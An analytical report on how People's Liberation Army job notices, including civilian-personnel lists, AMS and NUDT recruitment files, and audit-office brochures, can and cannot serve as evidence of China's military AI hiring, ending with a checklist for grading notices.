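# Chinese military recruitment notices as evidence of the People's Liberation Army's AI talent priorities

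## What are PLA recruitment notices, and who is hired through them?

A PLA recruitment notice is a public advertisement for work in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces under the Central Military Commission (CMC). Some notices are single rows in a national list of thousands of posts. Others are calls for lecturers at a military university, or brochures that a research institute sends to campus career offices. A typical notice lists the employer, the job title, the number of people wanted, the degree required and the academic disciplines the employer accepts, known as the specialty requirement. Many also describe the work, in anything from two words to a paragraph.

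Analysts outside China use these notices because the PLA does not publish project budgets or a list of who works where, and official statements on defense policy rarely describe the work of individual teams. But the PLA has to tell graduates what it wants so that the right people apply. In September 2024, a team at the Academy of Military Sciences (AMS), the PLA's main research organization, sought graduates who would join the military and go on to postgraduate study (军事科学院, 2024). The team described its work as building systems that test AI, trace the origin of software code and find vulnerabilities. It accepted degrees in fields from artificial intelligence to supply-chain security.

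Posts like these draw attention because of a policy the PLA calls intelligentization (*zhinenghua*), the modernization of its forces through AI and related technologies. In Chinese military writing, it follows two older goals, mechanization (equipping the force with modern vehicles, ships and aircraft) and informatization (linking them through networks and data). Since 2020, the Communist Party's leadership has told the PLA to pursue all three together. Speeches about intelligentization seldom identify the units that will do the work or the skills those units lack.

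### The organizations that hire

Below the CMC and its departments are five theater commands, which direct operations in their regions, and four services: the Army, Navy, Air Force and Rocket Force. Three large academic institutions also report directly to the CMC: AMS; the National Defense University, which educates senior officers; and the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which has its main campus in Changsha. All of these bodies advertise posts. So does the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force outside the PLA that also reports to the CMC and hires civilians in the same annual round. A count of PLA posts will therefore include some People's Armed Police posts unless they are filtered out.

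In April 2024, the CMC reorganized the part of this structure that matters most for AI. It dissolved the Strategic Support Force, which was created at the end of 2015 and combined the PLA's space, cyber, electronic warfare and communications units. The CMC replaced it with the Aerospace Force, the Cyberspace Force and the Information Support Force, which runs the PLA's networks. These three and the older Joint Logistics Support Force are the PLA's four "arms", which rank below the services.

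The change also affected the schools. The PLA formed a new Information Support Force Engineering University from an NUDT college and an Army school for communications NCOs, according to a 2025 guide to military academies on 环球网, the website of the newspaper *Global Times*. An employer can disappear from the lists without having closed, so anyone comparing notices from before and after 2024 has to match employers by their history.

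### Civilian personnel

Civilian personnel (*wenzhi renyuan*) are the main group that the PLA hires through public job notices. They do not hold military status, but they fill posts on the PLA's official establishment, the authorized list of positions in each unit, according to *孔雀蓝期待你的加入* (2026), a brochure for students by an AMS institute, 军事科学院系统工程研究院. Under the regulations, civilian personnel belong to the military workforce and also have the rights and duties of state employees. *军队医院文职人员招录现况与问题研究* (黄 and 刘, 2025), a study of hiring at military hospitals, lists the other basic categories as officers, NCOs and conscripts. Most civilian personnel work on an employment contract. The PLA can also use direct appointment for management posts, highly secret technical posts and serving members who convert to civilian status.

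The regulations divide the work into three kinds, according to the February issue of *PLA UPDATE* (2023), a newsletter from the US research organization CNA. Management personnel run offices. Professional technical personnel include teachers, scientists, engineers and doctors, and nearly all the AI research posts are in this category. Professional skills personnel operate and maintain equipment and provide support services.

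The national list leaves out skills posts. The CMC's Political Work Department (中央军委政治工作部), which runs the annual recruitment round, limited its latest full announcement, *2026年军队文职人员公开招考公告*, to management and technical posts. The services can hold their own tests for skills posts. The Navy (海军), for example, has issued a separate syllabus for a two-hour theory exam. An analyst who works only from the national list will therefore learn more about the people who design systems than about those who keep them running.

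English translations of the job category are confusing. In *People Win Wars*, Mei and Blasko (2020) call *wenzhi renyuan* "contract civilians", after a phrase in China's 2006 defense white paper. These are the civilian personnel described here, as distinct from contract staff, who have weaker ties to the PLA. Mei and Blasko use "civil cadres" for *wenzhi ganbu*, an older category of active-duty specialists without officer rank.

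### Officers, NCOs and temporary staff

Direct-selection officers also come from civilian universities, but they take a commission. The PLA began direct selection in 2020, after it canceled a program that signed up future officers at the start of their studies. It sought about 3,600 graduates in 2022 and about 3,500 in 2023, according to the April issue of CNA's *PLA UPDATE* (2023). Each service selects its own officers. The Army's openings in early 2023 were mainly for platoon commanders, staff officers, assistant translators and assistant engineers, so direct selection covers command as well as technical work. A recruit with a bachelor's degree starts as a second lieutenant and one with a master's degree as a first lieutenant.

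Military universities use the same route to recruit scholars. In its second batch of 2025, the National Defense University mainly sought new doctoral graduates from institutions in the "Double First-Class" program, through which the Chinese state gives selected universities and disciplines extra support (国防大学, 2025). NUDT also publishes an annual officer recruitment plan on its website (most recently 国防科技大学, 2026). The AMS team mentioned above offered a variant in which the recruit becomes both an officer and a research student. If applicants did not meet the enlistment requirements, AMS could still admit them as students without military status.

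Targeted-training non-commissioned officers (NCOs) enter younger and with a more practical education. The PLA sets a quota, vocational and technical colleges enroll students to fill it, and the graduates take technical jobs as NCOs. The public document is an enrollment plan that lists colleges, majors and places, and students typically respond to it years before they take up a military job. The PLA began running a version of the program with a pilot in 2012. A May 2026 report by the China Maritime Studies Institute (CMSI) at the US Naval War College dates the program's start to 2022, probably because the PLA renamed its NCOs from *shiguan* to *junshi* that year.

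Much less public information is available about postdoctoral researchers. In China they work at state-authorized "stations" for a fixed term, usually about two years. The AMS Institute of Systems Engineering lists one such station, along with five doctoral and four master's programs, but lists no vacancies for it. These posts matter because they bring specialists into military research without a permanent position, but so little is published about them that they are a poor basis for counting.

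Contract staff have ordinary labor contracts and are outside the official establishment. The employing unit hires them for support jobs and sometimes for project work, and the national list does not include them. They appear in the 2026 announcement only as possible applicants for civilian personnel posts. The Political Work Department offered extra marks on the general paper to contract staff with five years in the military, and preference over equally qualified applicants to the most valued among them. Some of the "new" civilian personnel in any year will therefore already have worked for the PLA.

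### People who join without answering a job notice

Most PLA personnel are not hired through recruitment notices. Mei and Blasko estimated in 2020 that the force had about 450,000 officers and civil cadres, 850,000 NCOs and 700,000 conscripts, and that it needed some 400,000 new conscripts a year. Provincial governments recruit those conscripts to meet quotas. Many NCOs are former conscripts who stayed on.

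The regular way to become an officer is to enter a military academy from school. In 2025, 22 academies took school leavers, including one each for the Aerospace, Cyberspace and Information Support Forces. Young soldiers can also win academy places by examination. The PLA assigns academy graduates to units internally, and it would move an experienced officer from a radar brigade to an AI laboratory the same way. None of these moves produces a vacancy that an outsider could find. According to CNA's account of the civilian regulations, the PLA can also transfer civilian personnel between units, and these transfers take priority over moves between military and civilian organizations.

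Public notices give a lopsided picture of the PLA's demand for AI talent because they show the skills it looks for outside its own schools. A unit that fills its AI posts with NUDT graduates may never advertise one, so a lack of notices does not necessarily mean that a unit is inactive in AI. Heavy advertising may reflect a shortage of people whom the academies do not produce in sufficient numbers. CNA similarly interprets direct-selection officers as filling gaps left by the academies' output.

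### The civilian channel from 2013 to the 2027 intake

China's State Council and the CMC issued the first civilian-personnel regulations in June 2005, and for years afterward official sources put the number of civilian personnel at about 20,000. Units recruited without a common national examination until 2013, when the PLA held what Beijing Review described as its first unified recruitment from the public. More than 100,000 people applied online, and the PLA planned to hire one in 38, which implies about 2,600 posts. For 2015, the PLA offered only 2,203 posts, and more than 20,000 people sat the test, according to CCAS's *CHINA-PLA*, a digest from an Indian research center.

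The military reforms of late 2015 then cut 300,000 personnel and reorganized the command structure. The next recruitment drive of this kind did not open until July 2018, as Xinhua's *Chinese military begins recruiting 'civilian personnel'* (2018) reported, under regulations the government had revised the previous November. The number of civilian posts the PLA advertised rose from 9,297 in 2018 to 19,523 in 2019, 27,073 in 2020 and 27,821 in 2021, then fell to 25,616 in 2022.

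Those are vacancies, not hires. Mei and Blasko put actual hiring in 2018 at 5,700. Even so, the five rounds advertised more than 109,000 posts in total, which makes it hard to accept the figure of "20,000 or so" civilian personnel that CNA repeated in 2023. That figure had circulated since 2006 and almost certainly describes the workforce before the expansion.

Most of the new posts had little to do with AI. The 2022 list included 6,074 posts in engineering, 4,993 in higher education, 4,615 in headquarters and office work, and 4,040 in medicine. Scientific research accounted for 1,444, under 6% of the total. A large intake therefore does not by itself indicate a large investment in technology, and finding the AI share requires reading each post.

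A second revision of the regulations took effect on 1 January 2023, according to Xinhua's *China enacts revised regulations for PLA civilian personnel management* (2023), though CNA gave the date as 4 January. CNA counted 76 articles in the new text, up from 62 in the 2017 version. The changes most relevant to AI concern pay. "Technology-intensive units" may now offer performance-based wages, and sought-after specialists can qualify for negotiated or project-based salaries closer to market rates. CNA interpreted the revision as an attempt to fix recruitment and retention problems.

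The annual recruitment round has not always opened at the same time of year. Xinhua's *Chinese military launches recruitment for civilian positions* (2019) and *Chinese military to launch recruitment for civilian positions* (2021) both describe spring rounds, while the two most recent rounds opened in November. The PLA launched the latest on 4 November 2026, according to *2027年军队文职人员公开招考工作全面展开* (2026) on 央广网, China National Radio's website.

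| Round | Online registration | Written test | Posts advertised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 22 October–5 November 2013 | 15 December 2013 | about 2,600 (implied) |
| 2018 | 12–22 July 2018 | 26 August 2018 | 9,297 |
| 2019 | 13–20 March 2019 | 28 April 2019 | 19,523 |
| 2021 | 7–13 April 2021 | 23 May 2021 | 27,821 |
| 2026 | 3–9 November 2025 | 14 December 2025 | no total in the announcement |
| 2027 | 5–10 November 2026 | 13 December 2026 (planned) | no total in the announcement |

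Because of the shift to autumn, a time series based on publication date will differ from one based on intake year. The 2021 list came out in 2021, but the 2026 list came out in 2025. The PLA plans to begin approving appointments for the 2027 intake in May 2027, so the needs shown in a November 2026 notice will not be filled before then.

The November list is also incomplete. Some posts, chiefly for holders of advanced degrees, are exempt from the written test. The Political Work Department releases these in batches, the first with the main list and the rest later, on dates it does not fix in advance. AI research jobs often require a doctorate, so a count that stops in November is likely to miss more of them than, for example, accounting jobs.

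The department tied the current round to the PLA's goal for its 2027 centenary. Its short launch statement contains nothing about AI or any other specialty. The specialties are in the post plan, where each row gives one employer's requirements.

### Where the notices appear, and how units hide their names

The Political Work Department runs the civilian recruitment round through the Military Talent Network (*jundui rencai wang*), the official website for the notices. For the 2026 intake, the department used the site to publish the post plan and an applicants' guide, take registrations, supply test syllabuses, and release scores, shortlists and the names of proposed hires. It also designated two mobile apps as official outlets for the notices, with names that translate roughly as "China Military Bugle" and "August 1 Pass". The National Defense University's officer plan was also published on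 the website.

University career sites also post much of this material for the students it targets. Sichuan University's site hosted the AMS institute's brochure, Lanzhou University's site hosted the National Defense University's call, and Central South University's site hosted the AMS team's notice. These copies are useful to researchers because they often include a posting date and may stay online after the original is gone.

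These documents need more care than the national list. The AMS institute labeled the needs in its brochure "long-term" and said it posts actual civilian vacancies, the application route and the results only on the Military Talent Network. The brochure's table shows which disciplines the institute values, including intelligence science, but counting its entries as posts would be a mistake. The AMS team's notice was an early appeal for candidates, who still had to register through the Ministry of Education's postgraduate admissions system. Commercial exam-preparation companies also republish job lists. The Political Work Department has accused some of them of false advertising and illegal operation, so it is safer to trace any post back to an official page.

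Many employers in the official lists appear under a cover designator, a five-digit number that replaces a military unit's true name in public documents. One appears in 中国军网's *2027年军队文职人员公开招考先面试后笔试岗位报考指南* (2026), a set of applicants' guides for arts and sports jobs published on the PLA's news website in October 2026. Most employers in the guides have plain names, such as the PLA's military band, but the last is the television station of "a certain unit" of Unit 63650. A job seeker can tell from that title what the work is, but not which organization it serves.

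Universities, hospitals and research academies generally recruit under their real names, but they can leave their subordinate units unnamed. The AMS institute's brochure, for example, divides its needs among eight subordinate units and identifies them only as "unit one" to "unit eight". Operational units are the most likely to use a five-digit designator. The PLA reissued many of these numbers in 2017 after its reforms, so the same number in a notice from 2014 and one from 2026 may belong to different organizations.

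## What can be learned from a single notice?

A recruitment notice is good evidence that an employer wanted a certain kind of person at a certain time. It may also show what the employer is building, depending on how much of the job it describes and who wrote it.

The rows of the national civilian list all have roughly the same fields, which are easiest to understand from jobs unrelated to AI. In 2024, the PLA Culture and Arts Center (解放军文化艺术中心) published a table of 12 non-artistic posts, most of them at the August First Film Studio, the military's film producer. Most people can picture a film technician's job, so they can easily see where each field would mislead a reader who had no other information.

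### The fields of a notice

The employer field is evidence that a particular organization has an opening, but the name can be too general. In the arts center's notice, two of the 12 posts are at the center itself and ten are at its film studio. An analyst who recorded only the parent organization would wrongly place the studio's vehicle mechanic at the center. Recording only "AMS" would likewise hide which of its many institutes does the work. If the employer uses a cover designator, the field provides only a number to match against other records.

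Post titles mostly indicate seniority. Five of the center's posts share the title "technician", though the jobs are recording sound, repairing military vehicles, building film sets, setting off pyrotechnics and operating lighting. For the 2026 intake, the Political Work Department set an age limit of 35 for junior technical posts and 45 for mid-level ones. "Assistant engineer" is a junior title, so the person hired is likely to be near the start of a career, and the opening does not suggest that the employer wants a project leader.

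The description of the work is usually the most useful field and often the shortest. The center wrote "archive work" for one post and "business management" for another. An analyst has direct evidence of what the recruit will do if the employer names a system or a task. Many overconfident readings come from guessing the work from the list of degrees when the entry is only "research" or "technical support".

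The number of people wanted roughly indicates the scale of hiring, but it can be provisional or missing. The center deferred to the official plan on the Military Talent Network for its numbers. Even a firm number does not show whether recruits would fill new posts or replace people who left.

A doctorate requirement often indicates a research post, but employers also set degree requirements for other reasons. The CMC Audit Office (中央军委审计署), which audits the military's finances, said in its brochure for the 2025 intake that its degree requirements depend on the local supply of graduates. It usually wants graduates of elite universities where graduates are plentiful, but accepts ordinary universities where they are scarce, if the applicant's discipline has a good enough national rating. Requirements can therefore differ between places even when the work is the same. The written-test exemption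 for some advanced-degree posts also gives an employer a reason to ask for more education than the job needs.

Analysts looking for AI rely heavily on the list of accepted disciplines, which is a filter on applicants that employers often make broad. For its pyrotechnics technician, the film studio accepted a bachelor's degree in ammunition engineering and explosion technology. Without the words "film and television pyrotechnics" beside it, that row would look like a weapons job. The arts center accepted three graduate fields for a post organizing office work: Marxist theory, Chinese literature, and systems science, which is common in military AI research. A computing degree is at least as versatile, so listing one shows only that the employer would consider applicants who have it.

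The "other conditions" column mixes political, educational and technical demands. Employers write it in their own words, so it can contain the most specific technical detail in the notice. For AI jobs, it tends to list programming tools and past project experience. It matters whether the employer requires a skill or only prefers it. A Party membership requirement is weak evidence of secret work, since the center required membership for its archivist and its office organizer.

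Location can help link a post to a known facility, but the place of work may differ from the employer's headquarters, and some employers offer a choice of cities. A cluster of posts in one city may only reflect where the employer has offices. For example, the audit office has 24 regional centers outside Beijing, and all except the one in Sanya are in provincial capitals or cities of the same rank.

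### An AMS team that tests AI and software

The September 2024 notice from AMS is much more detailed than a row in the national list. It combines four notices in one file. A single team was recruiting postdoctoral researchers, civilian personnel, research students who would become officers, and nine employees at AMS's National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology, a Beijing institute founded in 2017.

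The team described its work in the same words each time. It develops benchmarks for information and communications technology, in addition to its systems for testing AI and software code. It also drafts standards for assessing supply-chain security and for judging whether products are "autonomous and controllable". The nine jobs are the most specific part of the file.

| Job | People | Main duties | Skills and experience | Yearly pay before tax (yuan) |
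|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developer | 4 | Design, build and maintain systems | C/C++ or Python; preference for reverse engineering, large models, PyTorch or graph neural networks | 120,000–400,000 |
| AI engineer | 3 | Build an AI testing framework; develop and maintain test suites | Familiarity with AI | 160,000–400,000 |
| Standards manager | 1 | Organize the drafting of national and national military standards | Four years in standards work, two leading a team | 180,000–300,000 |
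| Test engineer | 1 | Test products, write reports, reproduce faults | Linux and Python; preference for experience testing Chinese-made products | 120,000–250,000 |

PyTorch is a software library for building neural networks, and graph neural networks are models that learn from data arranged as linked points. Reverse engineering here means figuring out how a program works from its compiled form.

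From the text alone, an analyst can report that a team presenting itself as part of AMS said it was building tools to test AI and wanted three engineers for that work, along with four software developers. The notice does not show that AMS was hiring people to build large language models. The team listed experience with large models as an advantage for the software developers but did not require it. The three engineers, who had "AI" in their job title, would write tests and needed only to be familiar with AI.

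AMS more likely wanted the machine-learning skills for analyzing software. A program can be represented as a graph in which functions are points and the calls between them are links. A graph neural network trained on such graphs can help match a piece of code to its source or find a known flaw. AMS also mentioned compilers and reverse engineering in the same job description, which fits this use well. This is still an inference, since AMS did not state what the neural networks were for.

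A Chinese cybersecurity alliance (中关村华安关键信息基础设施安全保护联盟) defined the phrase "autonomous and controllable" in *自主可控网络安全技术* (2025), an industry standard for testing software. A product qualifies if it meets security requirements and its core technology, parts and production do not depend on foreign countries or companies. Testers break a program into its components and identify each one's origin, license and known vulnerabilities. They then calculate the share of components that the developer wrote or took from Chinese open-source projects. A share of 95% or more earns the top score for technical control.

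Tests of this kind would explain why the AMS team accepted graduates in intellectual property and supply-chain security as well as computer scientists. But the standard came out nine months after the notice, and AMS was not among the organizations that drafted it. The standard helps explain the notice's vocabulary, but it is not evidence of how the AMS team's own tools work.

The standards manager's job has the clearest link to military use, because that person would work on *guojia junyong biaozhun* (GJB), the national standards for military products. Together with the testing work, this suggests that the team helps the PLA decide which software and AI products it can trust. AMS did not identify the AI systems it would test. They could be target-recognition models, commercial chatbots or something else, and the tests could measure accuracy, speed or security. The team also claimed "major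 research tasks" and stable cooperation with several research organizations, but it named none of them, so those claims add little evidence.

### Who wrote the AMS notice, and who would employ the recruits?

All four parts of the AMS notice list the same contact person, mobile number and email address, which is on a free commercial service. This looks odd beside the procedure at the National Defense University (国防大学), where applicants for officer posts had to register through the Military Talent Network and could choose only one post. The university then sent its shortlist to the provincial military authorities for medical and political checks. The AMS team instead asked prospective students to email their CVs and transcripts for a first screening before the official checks.

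A private email address is only a weak warning sign. NUDT's College of Science gave both a university address and a private one in a 2022 notice. The AMS Institute of Systems Engineering (军事科学院系统工程研究院) listed a commercial email address for each of its eight subordinate units, although it also gave landline numbers.

A more important gap is that the AMS team's section on civilian personnel doesn't refer to the Military Talent Network. Without a matching row in the official plan, that section is best read as an invitation to express interest. The file also has small mistakes, including a wrong character in the sentence about admitting students without military status. The most likely explanation is that the team assembled the file itself from several templates. If so, the file is a good source on how the team saw its own work, but not on which posts AMS had formally approved.

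Because the description is repeated, anyone counting notices could record one team as four. The discipline lists also differed by hiring route. For students and postdoctoral researchers, the team included artificial intelligence among the accepted fields. For civilian personnel, it left out artificial intelligence and added control engineering, communications, systems science, law and the digital economy. A search for "artificial intelligence" in the discipline field would therefore find this team through one hiring route and miss it through another, even though the team described its work identically in both.

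The nine jobs at the innovation institute were probably for contract staff. AMS told civilian applicants that they would be on the formal establishment and the military pay scale, and postdoctoral researchers that it would manage them as if they were on the establishment. It made no such promise for the nine jobs, but offered a salary range, paid leave and "five insurances and one fund", China's usual package of social insurance and a housing fund.

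The insurance does not settle the question, because civilian personnel receive similar benefits, but pay is a better clue. The CMC Audit Office (中央军委审计署) told applicants for the 2026 intake that new civilian personnel in Beijing take home about 11,000 yuan a month (132,000 a year) with a bachelor's degree and 15,000 (180,000 a year) with a doctorate, including housing subsidies. The AMS team offered software developers and AI engineers up to 400,000 yuan a year before tax, and required only a bachelor's degree. Even after tax, 400,000 yuan is well above the standard scale.

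In a similar notice, the College of Science offered full-time contract staff a negotiated salary of up to one million yuan and the same insurance package, on contracts of one to five years. It wanted both senior scientists and promising young researchers for these positions, so "contract staff" does not always mean junior support workers. The status of the AMS jobs remains somewhat uncertain because PLA employers can now also negotiate pay with sought-after civilian personnel, and AMS did not identify who would sign the contracts. Elsewhere in the file, the team offered a choice of offices in Beijing, Wuxi or Changsha, so a partner organization might be the legal employer.

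The distinction affects what an analyst can check later. The PLA publishes the names of people it proposes to hire through the open civilian round, but contract staff are not hired that way. If no names appear for the nine jobs, they may still have been filled.

### A brochure with disciplines but no vacancies

The brochure from the AMS Institute of Systems Engineering looks more official than the AMS team's file but contains much less information about the work. For each of its eight numbered units, the institute listed a contact and the disciplines it wanted, and required a doctorate. It gave no job titles, duties or numbers of posts.

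Computer science or computer engineering appears on six of the eight discipline lists. Intelligence science, the field closest to AI, appears on only one, together with mathematics, systems science and software engineering. An analyst could count one AI unit or six in the same brochure, depending on how they define one, and this problem grows when they count across many notices. Another list combines computing with textiles, food science and biomedical engineering. That team may well study soldiers' supplies, and its computing specialist may never work on AI.

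Some details help a little in identifying the unit behind a notice. One unit's telephone area code is for Tianjin, where the institute has a branch. But a city and six academic fields are rarely enough to identify a unit without other records.

The institute's staff probably wrote the brochure in about 2024, although Sichuan University hosted it in a folder dated May 2026. They described the institute's achievements over the "7 years" since its founding in September 2017. They also cited the civilian-personnel regulations that took effect in January 2023, which rules out a much earlier date. An analyst who relied on the upload date would place the institute's interest in intelligence science about two years too late, and might mistake an old need for a response to recent advances in AI.

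The "long-term" label on the institute's needs makes dating even harder. The College of Science likewise told applicants in 2022 that its notice would remain valid indefinitely. Such documents can show that an employer has a lasting interest in a field, but not that it increased its hiring in the year someone found the file.

### Computing graduates who audit accounts

The audit office of the Central Military Commission (CMC) illustrates how a large intake with computing degrees can have little to do with AI. For 2026, the office planned to hire about 130 civilian personnel, subject to approval from above. Its brochure listed computing, big data and software engineering among the main fields it wanted, alongside accounting, finance, economics and civil engineering. The brochure looks important because the office is one of the CMC's 15 departments, and a keyword search would probably flag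 it as a sign that the CMC was building up its data-science workforce.

In the job description, the office explained that computing graduates would carry out audits like their colleagues and also build and maintain the audit system's information technology. All the recruits would fill vacant posts in existing audit offices. Some of them might use machine learning to find suspicious payments, but the brochure contains no evidence of that.

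The previous year's brochure further weakens the case for expansion. For the 2025 intake, the audit office also planned to hire about 130 civilian personnel to fill vacancies, plus about ten officers. The wording about civilian hiring is almost the same in both years. The office may need a similar number of people each year, or someone may have reused the text without updating the estimate.

Comparing the two brochures can also mislead. "Big data" and "software engineering" appear in the 2026 text but not in the 2025 text, which used broad categories such as "computing". China's undergraduate catalog places both majors in the computing category, so their graduates could already have qualified in 2025. An analyst who tracked keywords would mistake this change in wording for a new demand for big-data skills.

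### A checklist for grading a notice

A notice deserves a high grade as evidence of AI work if it is traceable to an official source, has a reliable date and describes an AI task. A clear task in a notice of uncertain origin merits a middle grade, which is where the AMS team's file belongs. If the only sign of AI is an accepted degree, the grade should be low, however official the document. These checks cover most cases:

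1. Look for the same post on the Military Talent Network or the employer's own website. Treat a private email address as a reason to look harder, and do not reject a notice on that basis alone.
2. Date the text from graduation years, regulations and anniversaries mentioned in it, and record the upload date separately.
3. Check for a specific post, a number wanted and an application deadline. If they are missing, record a general interest in the field and no vacancies.
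4. Establish whether the recruit would be an officer, a civilian employee, a postdoctoral researcher or contract staff, and whether the same team is advertising through several routes.
5. Base any claim about AI on the duties first, required skills second and preferred skills third. Use the accepted disciplines only as support.
6. Compare the notice with the employer's previous one before calling the demand new or growing.

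## What is the National University of Defense Technology hiring for?

In its recent job notices, NUDT mostly seeks people with doctorates in computing, electronics and engineering, and it almost never names AI. In its doctoral admissions brochure, however, most of the supervisors in the computer science program offer AI as a research topic. The notices and the brochure differ partly because of how NUDT labels its vacancies, and probably also because it can train AI specialists itself and keep them.

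### A university that develops weapons

NUDT reports directly to the CMC and traces its origins to a military engineering institute founded in Harbin in 1953. In its doctoral brochure, *2026年博士研究生招生简章* (2025), the university says it has more than 7,000 teaching and research staff and 11 colleges that admit graduate students. Nine of the colleges are in Changsha. The College of International Studies is in Nanjing, and the College of Electronic Countermeasures, which works on jamming and electronic reconnaissance, is in Hefei.

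NUDT educates officers, but it also names research on advanced weapons and key defense technologies as one of its important tasks. It lists supercomputers, satellite navigation equipment, hypersonic propulsion and laser gyroscopes among its achievements. In a late-2024 recruitment call, the College of Aerospace Science reported more than 350 full-time teachers and research funding averaging over 1 billion yuan a year, which is very large for a teaching department.

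In its 2024 call for researchers abroad, NUDT (国防科技大学, 2024) described itself as "under the dual supervision" of the education and defense ministries and did not mention the CMC. The Chinese text has the same wording, so this is not a translation error. Analysts should still classify NUDT as a CMC institution, since it describes itself as one to the students it admits.

### The 2026–2027 officer plan, post by post

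NUDT (国防科技大学) advertised 11 posts in its direct-selection officer plan for 2026–2027, each for one person with a doctorate. Applicants' earlier degrees also had to come from "Double First-Class" universities or disciplines, and ten of the posts were open only to men.

| College or unit | Job | Work | Accepted disciplines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer Science | Assistant researcher | Research | Computer science, software engineering, integrated circuits |
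| Computer Science | Assistant researcher | Research | Quantum information, computer science, physics |
| Electronic Science | Assistant researcher | Research | Electronics (quantum electronics) |
| Aerospace Science | Lecturer | Teaching and research | Aerospace science, aircraft design |
| International Studies | Lecturer | Teaching and research | Global governance, international relations, diplomacy |
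| Electronic Countermeasures | Lecturer | Teaching and research | Communications, computer science, electronics, cybersecurity, software engineering |
| Electronic Countermeasures | Lecturer | Teaching and research | Communications, computer science, cybersecurity, software engineering, surveying |
| Meteorology and Oceanography | Lecturer | Teaching and research | Atmospheric science |
| Military and Political Basic Education | Lecturer | Teaching and research | Marxist theory, political science, Party history |
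| Test and training base, Xi'an | Engineer | Research | Computer science, control engineering, management science, software engineering |
| Test and training base, Xi'an | Assistant researcher | Research | Computer science, control engineering, communications, electronics |

None of the 11 posts names AI or intelligence science as a discipline, so a narrow count that requires one of them gives zero. A broad count that also includes posts accepting computer science gives six. Adding software engineering, control engineering or cybersecurity would not change the broad count, because every post that accepts one of them also accepts computer science.

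The plan has no posts at the College of Intelligence Science ("intelligence" here means machine intelligence, not espionage). It also has none at the colleges of Science, Systems Engineering, and Advanced Interdisciplinary Studies.

### Why neither count measures NUDT's AI effort

The broad count is too inclusive because NUDT described the work in every row only as "research" or "teaching and research". One of the two computer science posts is also open to physicists and specialists in quantum information, so the recruit may well work on quantum computing. The other is also open to chip designers. The plan doesn't indicate whether any of the six recruits would work on AI.

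It can also miss relevant posts. NUDT's notice *国防科大空天科学学院2023年诚邀英才* (2023) lists visual navigation and "intelligent gaming" (*zhineng boyi*) for aircraft among the specialties the College of Aerospace Science wanted. "Intelligent gaming" usually refers to algorithms that choose moves against an opponent. The college placed both specialties under aerospace science, the same discipline it accepts for its lecturer post in the current plan. That lecturer could work on AI for aircraft and would not appear in either count.

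The narrow count can miss AI posts because NUDT writes its plan in formal academic disciplines, and only one discipline in its doctoral catalog has AI in its name. Most of its AI researchers work under computer science, control engineering or communications. The count of zero is still slightly informative, because PLA employers can ask for graduates in intelligence science, as one AMS institute did in its brochure, and NUDT did not set aside any of these 11 posts for them.

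The plan's eleven recruits would also make up less than 0.2% of the university's teaching and research staff, so one extra post in computing would change the broad share by several percentage points but make no noticeable difference to NUDT's research.

### The 2024 call for researchers overseas

In September 2024, NUDT invited researchers working abroad to apply through the university for the Excellent Young Scientists Fund (Overseas), a grant program of China's National Natural Science Foundation. Applicants had to be born in 1985 or later and hold a doctorate, and they generally needed three years of continuous work experience overseas. Grant winners had to give up their foreign jobs and work full-time in China for at least three years.

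NUDT offered successful candidates a professorship with a permanent position and a salary of at least 550,000 yuan a year. They would also receive 3 million to 10 million yuan in research funding, including the state's contribution, and a settlement allowance of at least 600,000 yuan.

These terms applied to every eligible field, so they do not show that NUDT pays more for AI recruits. NUDT did not say how many people it wanted. The number it could hire this way would depend on how many of its candidates won grants.

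The stored copy of NUDT's own page has a heading for vacancies but no list of disciplines. A copy on the news site Sina Finance preserves the list, which covers 12 colleges, a research institute and the Xi'an test and training base. Ten of the 14 units wanted computer scientists, including the colleges of International Studies and of Meteorology and Oceanography. None named AI, not even the College of Intelligence Science, which asked for control, electrical and mechanical engineering, instrument science, computer science and optics.

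The October 2025 brochure lists 11 of the 12 colleges, omitting the College of Information and Communication in Wuhan. This is probably the NUDT college that the PLA used to form the Information Support Force Engineering University. Its departure would reduce any count of NUDT's computing vacancies after 2024, even if demand in the remaining colleges stayed the same.

The College of Aerospace Science ran its own version of the overseas program, with a salary floor of 600,000 yuan for recruits who joined as civilian personnel or contract staff. It also planned to pick 10 to 15 promising researchers a year and pay each 150,000 yuan a year for two or three years while they prepared to apply for the grant. It wanted a standing pool of 30 to 45 of these researchers by 2027. Those who won the grant but declined to join the college would have to repay the money. The college's list of wanted disciplines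 includes robotics and control engineering, but not AI or computer science.

### What happened to the AI label after 2019

In a 2019 hiring call, NUDT published a table of wanted specialties, and five of its 17 rows included artificial intelligence. Those rows also listed deep learning, computer vision, pattern recognition, big data and uncrewed aircraft design. None of these terms appeared in the 2024 overseas call.

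| Notice | Entries | Entries naming AI | Entries naming computer science |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 hiring call | 17 rows | 5 | 3 |
| 2024 overseas call | 14 units | 0 | 10 |
| 2026–2027 officer plan | 11 posts | 0 | 6 |

A change in wording explains these counts better than a collapse in AI hiring and a boom in computing, as with the audit office's brochures. In 2019, NUDT listed both formal disciplines and specific research topics, such as electromagnetic levitation and ceramic fibers. In 2024, it listed almost only formal disciplines, which do not include "deep learning". None of the five AI rows in 2019 included "computer science and technology", the formal name of the discipline, so searches for the two terms find different parts of the university.

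Evidence from the College of Intelligence Science supports this explanation. One row in the 2019 table combined AI with levitation technology, quantum sensing and pattern recognition, which closely matches the college's current research. The college did not name AI in the 2024 call, but its work on AI continued. In the doctoral brochure a year later, ten of its control engineering supervisors listed AI as a topic.

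Some fields appear only in the later call, including nuclear science, biology, and naval architecture and ocean engineering, but these may not be new interests. The College of Science was already looking for biologists and nuclear scientists in 2022.

### Civilian staff and postdoctoral researchers

The College of Science's October 2022 notice gives an unusually full account of how NUDT hires outside the officer plan. The college was recruiting through several routes at once:

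- New doctoral graduates could become direct-selection officers, with base pay of 160,000 yuan a year after tax, plus research allowances.
- Established researchers could join through "special enlistment" (*techao ruwu*), a route for bringing experienced civilian specialists into the officer corps.
- Civilian personnel could join through the open recruitment round, with base pay of 180,000 yuan. The college could also appoint senior researchers directly, on negotiated pay.
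- Postdoctoral researchers would normally receive two-year contracts at 190,000 to 400,000 yuan a year.

The postdoctoral route matters most for tracking talent because a person can move from temporary research to a long-term job without NUDT advertising the second position. At the end of the contract, a civilian postdoctoral researcher who met the conditions could become a directly appointed civilian employee, a full-time contract employee or, through special enlistment, an officer. NUDT also chose about ten postdoctoral researchers a year for a better-paid fellowship, and gave those who did well priority for the same three kinds of job.

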